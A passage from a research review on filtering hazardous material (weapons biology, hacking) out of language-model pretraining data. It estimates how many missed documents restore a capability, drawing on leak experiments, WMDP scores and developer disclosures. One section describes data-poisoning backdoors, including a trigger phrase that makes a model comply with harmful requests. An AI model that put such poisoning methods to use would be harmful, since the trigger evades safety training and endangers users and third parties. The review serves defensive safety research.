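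A model that has learned a fact only weakly may be able to choose the right answer from a list but not give it unprompted. This difference between types of test could explain why two studies of Wikipedia found different effects of model size. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly on rare facts. In *LMEnt*, larger models did better on facts with at least 100 shared passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones. Developers who check a filter with multiple-choice questions may therefore detect knowledge from missed documents before a user could get it with an open question.

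A high exposure count can be misleading when the wording is repeated. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model that sees each biography only in the same sentences can memorize the text and still fail almost completely to use the facts in other tasks. Chang and colleagues found a smaller difference between identical and varied wording. Identical repeats gave larger gains at first, but the model also forgot them faster. Measured on the original sentences, the forgetting rate was 0.25 for identical repeats and 0.21 for varied wordings, and the two groups had reached similar levels about 2,000 steps into the experiment. Their model had already trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and saw each passage only ten times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs from scratch on biographies alone. In either case, a hundred copies of one missed document probably teach a model less than a hundred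 independent descriptions would.

Short statements can teach more per token than long ones. Gu and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and added condensed versions that gave only each person's name, birth date and occupation. When the condensed versions had 30% as many tokens as the originals, the model learned 20 times as many facts, although the total share of biographical text stayed the same. A table of chemical properties that a filter misses might therefore do more harm than its length suggests.

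Larger models generally need fewer exposures. In the OLMo experiment, the seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the one-billion-parameter model, but training a model for longer beforehand didn't increase the gain. Size alone has not made rare facts easy to learn. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to reach high accuracy on rare facts. Their estimate used models from 2022 and assumed that developers would change only model size. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rarely mentioned knowledge, even though larger models do better on average.

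### What 250 poisoned documents do and do not show

Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size they tried. This might suggest that 250 missed documents would restore dangerous knowledge in a model of any size.

The experiments support part of this. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models and found that those given the same number of poisoned documents learned the behavior at a similar point in training, whatever their size. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. The largest model's training data contained a poisoned document only about once every billion tokens, more than twice the gap in the OLMo experiment, so gaps of that length don't always prevent learning.

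The figure of 250 poisoned documents is much harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The model only had to learn that gibberish follows the trigger, not to remember particular tokens, since they were different every time. By contrast, a model learning one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies must get every detail right. They calculate that each biography contains about 48 bits of information besides the name, which is far less than a body of technical knowledge contains.

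The researchers also wrote the poisoned documents so that a model would learn from them. Every document demonstrated the same behavior at length, and the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. By comparison, Gaber and colleagues used about 20,000 tokens to expose a model to one fact 1,000 times. A real hazardous document usually covers many subjects and may mention a given fact only once and in passing, or get it wrong.

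In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger phrase. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. These experiments are no closer to the problem of dangerous knowledge, even though they involve harmful requests, because the model had already been through ordinary pretraining and the poison mainly taught it when to comply, whereas a model pretrained on filtered data would have to learn the knowledge itself.

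Some hazardous facts might instead need fewer than 250 documents. A filtered model still knows a great deal of ordinary chemistry and biology that a missed document may build on, whereas a meaningless trigger is unrelated to anything the model knows. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more examples, so their result sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many documents a model needs to learn a hazardous fact.

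### From facts to a capability

Most dangerous tasks require many facts at once. Suppose a task needs m facts, and the model knows each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it knows them all is q^m. For a task with 20 facts:

| Chance of knowing each fact | Chance of knowing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On this calculation, an imperfect filter could still do a lot of good. If it lowered the model's accuracy on a test of individual facts modestly, from 95% to 80%, the chance of the model knowing everything needed for the task would fall from 36% to 1%. But as more documents get through, the capability could return quite suddenly after a long period in which only scores on individual facts improved.

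However, the assumption of independence probably overstates how well the filter works. A single laboratory protocol may state all 20 facts. If a model needs 300 exposures to each fact, 300 missed protocols would be enough, compared with 6,000 missed documents that state one fact each. Clustered misses make the smaller number more relevant. The model also may not need all 20 facts, because a user can look up a few missing ones or try several answers and see which works.

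However, a model can know facts and still be unable to combine them. Chang and colleagues tested the model on sentences that required combining several statements from a passage. Each exposure improved performance on these sentences less than on the original sentences or paraphrases of them. But the gains faded more slowly, at a rate of 0.20 compared with 0.25 after identical repeats. The ability to combine facts may therefore take more exposures to develop but last longer.

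Gu and colleagues tested a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document that contained the word "slope" with worked examples using randomly chosen points, and mixed the collection with ordinary web text. As with the biographies, models failed almost completely if they were below a certain size or if the examples made up too small a share of their training data, while models above the threshold succeeded. So a procedure can have its own threshold, separate from those of the facts it uses.

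Slope calculation is a short procedure, though, and none of these studies counted the exposures needed for a task that requires dozens of real facts. Researchers have come closer by leaving a known share of an entire subject in the training data and measuring how much of the model's ability in that subject returns.

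## Experiments that let a known share of the forbidden text through

Two groups of researchers have deliberately set a filter's error rate, trained models on the text that got through, and measured how much the models learned. Shilov and colleagues did this with Spanish, and Rathi and Radford with medicine. Such experiments give the most direct evidence of the harm missed text does, but they are rare. Glarou and Jaggi, for instance, did not systematically vary their classifier's quality.

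### Spanish stories that get past the filter

Shilov and colleagues used English and Spanish children's stories to try to train a 64-million-parameter model that knew English but not Spanish. To imitate a filter with 99% recall, they removed 99% of the Spanish stories and trained on the other 1% along with all the English ones. They repeated this at higher miss rates, and for comparison trained one model with no Spanish (a perfect filter) and one with all of it (no filter). The simulated filter never removed an English story, so its only errors were missed Spanish stories.

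When the filter missed only 1% of the Spanish stories, the model's loss on Spanish was noticeably lower than with perfect filtering. When the same 1% was left unlabeled, a parameter localization method kept the loss close to the perfect filter's.

Part of such a drop could come from the model merely learning which tokens occur in Spanish. A model that has never seen Spanish gives many Spanish tokens a probability near zero, which makes its loss very high, and a handful of stories would be enough to lower it. The researchers therefore adjusted every finished model, including the perfectly filtered one, before measuring its loss. For each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, they added one number that raises or lowers the token's probability in every context, and they fitted these numbers on text in both languages. The adjustment was incomplete because the fitting gave English loss 100 times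 the weight of Spanish loss. Still, the quick drop remained afterward, which suggests that the models had learned something about how Spanish words fit together.

### What a 1% miss rate means here

The Spanish stories contain 718 million tokens and the English ones 466 million. (The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was built mainly for English and cuts Spanish words into more pieces.) The unfiltered model trained for 33,120 steps with 128 stories in each, or about 4.2 million stories, half of them Spanish. From these figures it is possible to work out what each miss rate lets through:

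| Share of Spanish missed | Spanish tokens | Spanish stories | Share of all training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 72,000 | 210 | 0.015% |
| 0.1% | 720,000 | 2,100 | 0.15% |
| 1% | 7.2 million | 21,000 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 144 million | 420,000 | 24% |
| 100% (no filter) | 718 million | 2.1 million | 61% |

In this experiment, a filter with 99% recall let through about 21,000 Spanish stories. In the earlier example of a billion-document corpus, a filter with 98% recall left only 200 hazardous documents, or one in every five million documents. A filter would need 99.99% recall to leave about 200 Spanish stories. Because Spanish is far more common in this experiment than weapons material is on the web, a developer whose hazard filter has 99% recall should not expect the same drop in loss.

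The exposure counts from the fact-learning experiments help explain why 1% was enough to have an effect. In the experiment with invented facts, accuracy rose fastest over roughly the first 300 exposures. A word that makes up one in every 24,000 tokens appears 300 times in 7.2 million tokens of Spanish. Children's stories reuse a small set of simple words, so the 1% sample probably repeated most of the common ones often enough for the model to learn them.

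Spanish may also be easier to recover than technical knowledge. Every Spanish story had an English version in the training data, so the model only had to learn Spanish words for events it could already describe in English. With a missed document about a laboratory method, the model would have to learn the method itself.

### The curve from tokens to loss

Shilov and colleagues also converted losses on Spanish into amounts of Spanish text, to measure how much their localization method let through. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's final loss. To convert another model's loss, they found the two ordinary models with the closest losses and drew a straight line between them. Suppose the models trained on 5 million and 10 million Spanish tokens had losses of 4.0 and 3.6. A loss of 3.9 is a quarter of the way from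 4.0 to 3.6, so it corresponds to 6.25 million tokens.

Training a model on data from a leaky filter is the same as training it on clean data plus the text the filter missed, so the curve also shows how missed text affects a filtered model, including at miss rates below 1%. The researchers matched one localized model to 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.13% of the total, so even that little Spanish apparently had a measurable effect on loss.

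However, this curve does not include the adjustment for token probabilities, so some of the improvement from the first few hundred thousand tokens may be the trivial kind, in which the model learns only that Spanish tokens exist.

### Flipped labels in a medical filter

Rathi and Radford started with a real classifier, which labels each token as medical or not, and made it worse by flipping some of its labels at random. They then trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. They calculated the resulting error rate as follows:

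error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Here a is the classifier's original accuracy, 0.89, and r is the share of labels flipped. A final label is correct if the classifier was right and its label was not flipped, which has probability a(1 − r), or if the classifier was wrong and its label was flipped, which has probability r(1 − a). The error rate is 11% with no flips, 18.8% (1 − 0.801 − 0.011) with a tenth of the labels flipped, and 50% with half flipped, when the labels contain no information.

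The compute slowdown on medical text fell as the error rate rose, roughly following a power law. The first increases above 11% reduced it the most, and it then leveled off.

Simple counting would produce a curve of this shape. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so a model with a tenth of the parameters trained on a tenth of the text and used a hundredth of the computation. Now suppose that a filter misses a tenth of the medical text. A large model trained behind it sees as much medical text as an unfiltered model a tenth of its size. If the amount of medical text were all that mattered, the two would be equally good at medicine, and the slowdown would be 100-fold. In general, for a miss rate m:

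slowdown ≈ 1 / m²

At a miss rate of 1%, the formula gives a 10,000-fold slowdown, and at 2%, only 2,500-fold. Between 50% and 51%, the slowdown barely changes, falling from 4.0-fold to 3.8-fold. So the first misses can weaken the filter the most, and later ones very little, even if there is no threshold at which the model suddenly learns medicine. The formula probably overstates the slowdown, because a larger model learns more from each token than a smaller one.

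### What the flips leave out

Random flipping also creates false positives, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of misses. Suppose 20 of every 100 tokens are medical and the classifier labels all 100 correctly. Flipping a tenth of the labels releases two medical tokens and removes eight harmless ones. Losing harmless text makes a model somewhat worse at everything, including medicine, which would hide part of the effect of the misses.

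*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) varied the two kinds of error separately, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to training prompts that calls for an unwanted trait, such as flattering the user. The model then tends to associate the trait with the instruction instead of showing it everywhere. The researchers simulated misses by replacing some of the roughly 1,250 clean answers to ordinary prompts with answers that showed the trait. Replacing 5% of them, about 60 answers, raised the trait's average score from about 22 to 30 on a 100-point scale, and higher miss rates raised it further. False positives had comparatively little effect. The result suggests that misses rather than false positives also caused most of the damage in the medical experiment, although a trait like flattery is quite different from medical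 knowledge.

The flips also affected single tokens rather than whole documents. If a tenth of the labels flip, the model trains on about a tenth of the medical tokens in every passage, whereas a document filter with 90% recall would let through a tenth of the documents whole. A whole document can teach a procedure from start to finish, while scattered tokens give the model a little practice on every subject. How much the model learns from those tokens may depend on whether the words around them remain in its context. One version of Rathi and Radford's filter keeps the blocked tokens as context but does not train the model to predict them, and another replaces them with a placeholder.

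The error rates are also hard to compare with those of a hazard filter. Even the best classifier in this experiment had an error rate of 11%, so "small errors" here means an increase from 11% to perhaps 20%, and the experiment cannot show what happens between 98% and 99.9% recall. However, 11% almost certainly overstates how much medical knowledge got through. Rathi and Radford produced their reference labels automatically, from patterns in another language model's internal activity, and describe them as noisy, so a classifier's label could be correct even where it differs from theirs. By the counting formula, a filter that missed 11% of the medical text could slow learning by about 83-fold at most. Their largest model showed a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, which would correspond to a miss rate of about 1%.

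Two further experiments in the same paper avoid the problems of random flipping. In one, Rathi and Radford filtered the data with each of the six classifiers they had developed, setting each threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 on web text. Models trained on data filtered by the better classifiers generally came closer to the goal of knowing little medicine and a lot about everything else. Real mistakes therefore matter as well as random ones, and their effect is visible even with fairly modest differences between classifiers.

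The other experiment switched the filter on late, so the model trained on all the medical text before that point and almost none of it afterwards. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, as measured by the slowdown. This is a very large amount of missed text. Although it came early, with most of training left for the model to forget it, the model evidently did not forget enough to make up for the delay.

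### Lower thresholds as a remedy

Rathi and Radford argue that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer lowers its threshold far enough and trains a large enough model. Suppose again that 20 of every 100 tokens are medical, and that an aggressive filter removes 19.8 of them along with 40 of the 80 harmless ones. That leaves a hundredth of the medical text and half of the harmless text. By the same counting formula, the slowdown would be 10,000-fold on medicine and fourfold on everything else. A developer with enough computation could accept the fourfold slowdown to get the 10,000-fold slowdown on medicine.

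To test this, they trained models with up to 521 million parameters at a range of filter thresholds, each set by the share of tokens it would remove. In a related comparison, that share ran from 3% to 50%. As the models grew, the more aggressive filters did bring them closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. But at any given size, removing more text also made the models worse at other subjects.

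The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one they make, because they lowered the threshold of their best classifier, not a poor one. A lower threshold catches missed passages that scored just below the cutoff, but not those that scored close to zero, such as a forum post in a language the classifier handles badly. It could not have repaired the flipped labels either, since a random flip is as likely to hit a high-scoring token as a low-scoring one.

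The amount of data lost to an aggressive threshold also depends on the subject. Medicine is a large part of the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, and removing half of all tokens would be drastic for any developer. Weapons material is much rarer, so a filter can reject documents on weak evidence and still discard only a small part of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues did this in their stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and rejected every document that the keyword list flagged. But the harmless text that such a filter removes comes mostly from neighboring subjects, such as ordinary microbiology, so a small loss overall could still be serious for a model meant for biologists.

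Scale works as a remedy because a large model can learn a subject well from a reduced amount of harmless text, but the same efficiency would also help it learn from a small amount of hazardous text that the filter missed. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might pick up a dangerous capability from a few missed samples, and they call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

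### Whether the ability returns suddenly

Neither experiment found a safe number of missed documents. If there were one, the model's loss would match a perfectly filtered model's until enough text got through, and only then fall. In the filtering runs, the loss on Spanish had already dropped at the lowest miss rate. In the other experiment, the slowdown followed a power law, which has no range where the slowdown stays constant, because each doubling of the error rate divides it by the same factor.

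However, neither experiment tested the small amounts of missed text where a flat stretch would be most likely. A developer filtering weapons text may miss only a few hundred documents, far fewer than the 21,000 stories in the 1% run. Gu and colleagues' small model learned almost nothing from biographies when they made up too small a share of its training data, so flat stretches do exist for some kinds of knowledge, and a smooth average loss could hide them.

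The steep start of the Spanish curve is weak evidence that the first missed documents are the most dangerous, because a high loss is easier to reduce than a low one. A model's first gains in Spanish probably come from learning very common words, which reduces the loss a lot without enabling the model to write a coherent paragraph.

Loss can mislead in the other direction as well. Suppose that a question has one correct answer, ten tokens long, and that the model's loss on each token is L. The probability that it produces the whole answer is e^(−10L):

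| Loss per token | Chance of producing the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 37% |

Someone who counted only correct answers would therefore see a steady fall in loss from 1.0 to 0.1 as a sudden gain in ability. Following dangerous instructions requires getting whole steps right, so the count of correct answers may be closer to what a developer cares about. This also means a filter could let through enough text to lower the loss substantially before the model became any more useful.

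The models in these experiments were too small for standard tests of ability at each miss rate. Rathi and Radford gave medical exam questions to their smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones did too badly for the scores to be useful in measuring the effect of filtering. They could use the questions only with their 1.8-billion-parameter models, and the label-flipping experiment, which stopped at 521 million parameters, relied on loss instead. Shilov and colleagues also relied on loss, and warn that it may not reflect performance on real tasks. The experiments show that a model's predictions start to improve when only a small share of a plentiful subject gets through, but not how much must get through before the model can use it. Researchers have tested abilities directly in larger models, but they have mostly trained those models behind one or two real filters rather than at a range of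 chosen error rates.

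## Models trained behind real filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained models large enough to be given a test of hazardous biology knowledge. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages. The last 50 billion, the *annealing* phase, mixed web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and practice questions. They included plenty of science in this phase so that the unfiltered model would do well on the test, which gave the filters more knowledge to remove.

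The test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on subjects such as virology, viral genetics and bioterrorism. The questions cover facts and laboratory methods related to biological weapons, but none that are dangerous in themselves.

### Two filters for hazardous biology

To build their keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the hazardous subjects. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection that also included general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. Some are names of obscure viruses or cell lines, but others, such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", are common in ordinary writing.

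The *strong filter* removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The *weak filter* differed only in the annealing phase, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared about half of them, so the filter removed 5.0%. Random guessing would score 25% on the first four tests in this table:

| | WMDP-Bio, all questions | WMDP-Bio, hard to guess | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
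|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

WMDP-Bio has three versions because many of its questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. Always picking the longest option would score 46%. The researchers showed three other language models the options without the questions, and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right. The "hard to guess" column covers the remaining 868. For the "options hidden" column, the researchers separately measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers as a reply to the question, and counted the most probable as its choice, so the model never saw the answers side by side.

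Both filters clearly worked, with little or no loss of general knowledge, but how well depends on the test. On the hard-to-guess questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above it, so they kept at least half of the advantage. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models kept almost none of it.

Missed documents could explain this difference, because weakly learned facts are easier to detect when a model can choose from a list. But the filtered models may also just be good at guessing, because the hard-to-guess set still includes questions that one or two of the three models guessed correctly.

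A failed experiment supports the second explanation. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then trained filtered models on the rewrites to try to reduce their knowledge further. The models' test scores often went up. False papers shouldn't teach true answers, so the researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models pick the options that looked right. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that the filtered models scored low because the filter had removed their practice with multiple-choice questions. Extra practice raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, so the gap between them didn't change.

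The researchers also trained a model with the classifier reviewing flagged documents in both phases. This should let through more hazardous text than the strong filter, because the classifier can wrongly clear a document that the keyword list caught. The model scored 35.3% on the hard-to-guess questions and 25.7% with the options hidden. Both scores are within about 1.3 points of those under the strong filter, which is within chance variation for tests of this length, so any hazardous text the classifier let back in had no measurable effect.

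O'Brien and colleagues also released a version that would provide more evidence about missed documents, but they left it out of their main tests. Its filter used a classifier threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105 and removed only 0.9% of the web pages and 2.0% of the annealing documents.

### The 98% recall figure

O'Brien and colleagues report 98% recall and 44% precision for the keyword list alone. They report no recall for the classifier, or for the list and classifier together. Since the two-stage filter removes a document only if both flag it, its recall can't be higher than the list's. For example, if the classifier caught 95% of the hazardous documents that reached it, the combined recall would be about 93%.

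The precision figure doesn't apply to the web either, because hazardous documents were far more common in both versions of the test set than they are in a real corpus. Precision was 58% on a test set of scientific papers and rewritten papers, and 44% once the researchers added web pages.

The paper does include data for a better estimate. To train their classifier, the researchers had a language model label about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged, and it judged 8,538 of them hazardous. If those pages were typical, the list's precision on the web was about 11%, so roughly eight of every nine pages the strong filter removed were harmless.

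The same figures give a rough count of the missed documents. The list flagged 8.4% of 410 million web pages, or about 34.5 million. If 11% of those were hazardous, the list caught 3.9 million hazardous pages. If its recall on the web was also 98%, it missed about 80,000 more. At the corpus's average of around 1,200 tokens per page, that is about 100 million tokens, or 0.02% of the web text. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the estimate relies on a language model's labels and on a recall measured mostly on scientific papers.

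The 80,000 missed documents had little effect, although 250 documents were enough to poison a model. One likely reason is that the keyword list mostly missed documents with little technical detail, such as news stories and opinion pieces. It misses a document only if the document contains at most one of 6,178 technical terms, and a text that explains a laboratory method in virology will almost always use more. The random label flips in the medical experiment did not favor such documents, so they may overstate the harm from a keyword list's mistakes.

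The missed pages would also have covered many different facts. WMDP-Bio tests details such as which mutations appeared in a particular flu experiment, and the fact-learning experiments suggest that a model needs tens or hundreds of exposures to learn a detail like that. Few such details would appear that often in pages with almost no technical vocabulary.

A keyword list would do much worse on documents that describe a procedure in plain or coded language. It would also do poorly on text in other languages, which the experiment couldn't test because all the web pages were in English.

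### Anthropic's weapons filter

Chen and colleagues filtered a wider range of material, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled documents, so they used a language model to write some. It produced harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. They then compared several classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

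F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model working from written instructions, had the highest F1, 0.96, but running it on a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. The researchers instead chose a much smaller model they had trained for the task, which scored 0.94. They don't report its precision and recall separately, and an F1 of 0.94 is consistent with any recall from 89% to 100%.

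O'Brien and colleagues avoided most of this computation by starting with a keyword list, and their whole pipeline used less than 1% as much compute as training.

Chen and colleagues also checked their filter's precision by reading a sample of the documents it had flagged, and found that these did contain the kind of information they wanted to remove. They came closer to checking recall when they added a second detector, which flagged documents that mentioned many names from a list of hazardous things. If the classifier had been missing a lot of important documents of this kind, removing them should have lowered the model's weapons knowledge further. Adding the detector brought no consistent improvement, and the researchers suggest that the classifier was already catching most of these documents. The test does not cover hazardous documents that don't use the listed names.

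To measure the filter's effect, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Both datasets had the same number of examples because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in scores on general knowledge, prose and code. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's advantage over chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

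By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of the advantage on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions. The two results are fairly close, even though O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much and Chen and colleagues picked a threshold that spared useful knowledge.

Chen and colleagues' result doesn't mean that two-thirds of the dangerous knowledge got through. Their unfiltered model had little of that knowledge to begin with, and WMDP's giveaway questions could account for much of the advantage that remained after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model still got 49% of the giveaway questions right. Some of the remaining advantage may also come from ordinary chemistry and biology, which both teams tried to keep. To isolate the effect of missed documents, either team would have needed a model trained behind a perfect filter, but nobody has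 perfect labels for real weapons text.

### Passages inside documents that pass

Rathi and Radford's medical experiments give some idea of how much hazardous passages in otherwise harmless documents matter. One article in their data is about growing vegetables in water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence.

The 1.8-billion-parameter models showed a slowdown on medical text of about 30-fold with a document filter and more than 7,000-fold with a token filter, which removes only the medical words. The document classifier's errors don't obviously explain this gap. Its F1 score on web text was 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the token classifier, although each was scored against its own kind of label. This suggests that the model trained with the document filter learned a good deal of medicine from passages in documents that the classifier had correctly passed.

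The evidence is less clear than it looks, because some of the medical text may have come from whole documents that the classifier missed. An F1 of 0.94 allows for a recall as low as 89%, so up to 11% of medical documents could have got through. By the earlier counting formula, 1 / m², those documents alone would limit the slowdown to about 83-fold, and stray passages would explain only the drop from 83-fold to 30-fold. If recall was closer to 99%, stray passages would explain nearly all of the shortfall. Rathi and Radford don't separate the two sources.

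Comparing the models by loss also favors the token filter, because a model that has never had to predict medical words will give them a low probability, whatever it understands about medicine. Rathi and Radford recognize this problem, so they also tested the models on questions. Both filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but the model trained with the token filter did worse on the US licensing exam and on the medical part of MMLU.

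The difference was clearer when the models had to write answers to common health questions. A language model scored the answers written after token filtering as 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering reduced correctness less. So stray passages do seem to affect usable knowledge, though probably by much less than the ratio between 30 and 7,000 suggests.

A developer can also catch stray passages by removing more documents. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flags a document if two listed terms appear anywhere in it, and their classifier divides long documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of that loss on models with 521 million parameters by trying a range of thresholds for document filters and token filters. When the two kinds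 of filter suppressed medical knowledge equally, the models trained with token filtering were better at biology.

The choice may matter less for weapons text than for medicine, because instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen rarely appear in passing, while medical remarks turn up in articles about almost anything. But hazardous facts can be short, and a review article on vaccines might include one in a paragraph that no document classifier would detect.

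### Whether larger models need better filters

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as models grew. However, they cite several groups, including Shilov and colleagues, that are concerned developers might need a better classifier for every new generation of models, because larger models generally learn more from each example.

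Roland and colleagues found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. They trained models on web text, code and scientific papers, plus a small amount of specialist text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For the filtered models, they left out all the specialist subjects except virology. Larger filtered models had lower compute ratios on the missing subjects, while their performance on general text and virology stayed close to that of unfiltered models.

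They suggest that this happens because models of different sizes learn different things. A small model improves on nuclear physics papers mostly by learning general things about language, such as grammar and common words, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned these, so more of its further improvement comes from facts about nuclear physics, which are missing from the filtered model's training data.

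Larger filtered models are still better at the missing subject than smaller ones, even when their compute ratio is lower. They just improve more slowly than unfiltered models do. Suppose an unfiltered model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.10), where C is computation, and a filtered model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). With 100 times more computation, the filtered model's loss falls by 21%. An unfiltered model needs only ten times more computation for the same improvement, so the slowdown has grown tenfold.

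For a developer, a model's absolute level of skill may matter most. If models become dangerous at a certain level, a slowdown means it takes a larger model to reach that level, but doesn't rule out reaching it.

The two sets of experiments also differ in what they can show about missed documents. Roland and colleagues knew where each specialist paper came from, so their filter made no mistakes in removing them, although the general web text presumably contained some pages on the same subjects. Their scaling runs therefore show mainly that accurate filtering works better in larger models. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

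Rathi and Radford's filters did make mistakes. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the amount of missed medical text grew too, yet the slowdown still increased with model size. This is better evidence against the pessimists, but it only covers models up to 1.8 billion parameters.

The trend may not continue forever. Under the counting formula, if a filter lets through a fixed share m of the medical text, the slowdown shouldn't rise far above 1 / m². A small model would start well below this limit, because most of what it learns is general language. As models grew, the slowdown would rise and then level off near the limit. For a document filter that misses 11% of medical text, the limit is 83-fold, and Rathi and Radford's largest model had already reached 30-fold.

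Rathi and Radford call the possible reversal of this trend in much larger models U-shaped scaling. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few samples the filter missed. It might also learn the skill from a few examples in its prompt, perhaps ones it found with a search tool, and even a perfect filter wouldn't prevent that. They think filtering would still be useful, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length to make up for it, giving monitoring software more text from which to detect what the model was doing.

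Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. If a filter's recall stays fixed, a corpus ten times larger contains ten times as many missed documents, and the number of exposures needed to learn a fact stays roughly constant or falls as models grow. So a larger model could learn more hazardous facts from missed documents while falling further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. None of these scaling studies ran the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to keep the number of missed documents fixed, increase the model's size, and count the facts it learns.

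### What developers disclose about released models

Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, but the developers have published little about how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed disclosures up to mid-2025 from companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the companies said precisely what text it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had evaluated the results. Without a recall figure or even the share of documents removed, outsiders can't estimate how many hazardous documents remained.

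Moonshot has been more open about the effect of its filtering. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-parameter class, about 600 times larger than the biggest model in Roland and colleagues' experiments. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material while trying to keep general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for the version without these measures.

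The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but its score fell by only about a tenth. The Indian Express reports that the model still did better than its predecessor.

Outside testers had found an earlier model in the series, Kimi K3, to be limited at hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts, whereas the models best at hacking succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. NIST's test differed from Moonshot's and covered only the earlier model, so it can't show how much Kimi K3.1 Pro improved.

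The scores can't show how much of the remaining 81% is due to documents the filter missed. Suppose that a perfectly filtered version of the same model would score x%. Missed documents then account for 81 − x points. That is only 1 point if x is 80, but 41 points, about half of the model's score, if x is 40. Moonshot compared a version that had the measures with one that didn't. Neither had a perfect filter, so the comparison can't be used to find x.

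There are good reasons to think x is fairly high. A security flaw is usually a programming mistake, so a model that has learned to find and fix mistakes in ordinary code has learned much of what it needs to find flaws. Writing an attack also takes general programming skill and the ability to plan many steps ahead. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents. Virology details fit this description much better than hacking does.

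Some hacking text may also have stayed in the training data because no filter checked it. The News describes Moonshot removing material from mid-training, which follows the main part of pretraining, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes. If the company didn't filter the main pretraining text, the model could have read a lot of security writing there.

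The 9.5-point drop is also hard to interpret because reinforcement learning left out hacking tasks. Removing those tasks reduced the model's practice at a skill, while filtering documents reduced the facts it could learn. The drop combines both effects, so it doesn't measure what document filtering achieved on its own.

Moonshot could learn more by training a third version with a stricter filter and the same practice tasks. If the score fell well below 81%, the cause could be the removal of hacking documents that the earlier filter missed, or of harmless text removed along with them. To tell these apart, the company could put a known number of the removed hacking documents back and see how quickly the score recovered. This would be very expensive with a full-size model, but a smaller one from the same family might be enough if it could already do some of the tasks.

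## How little fine-tuning text restores a filtered capability

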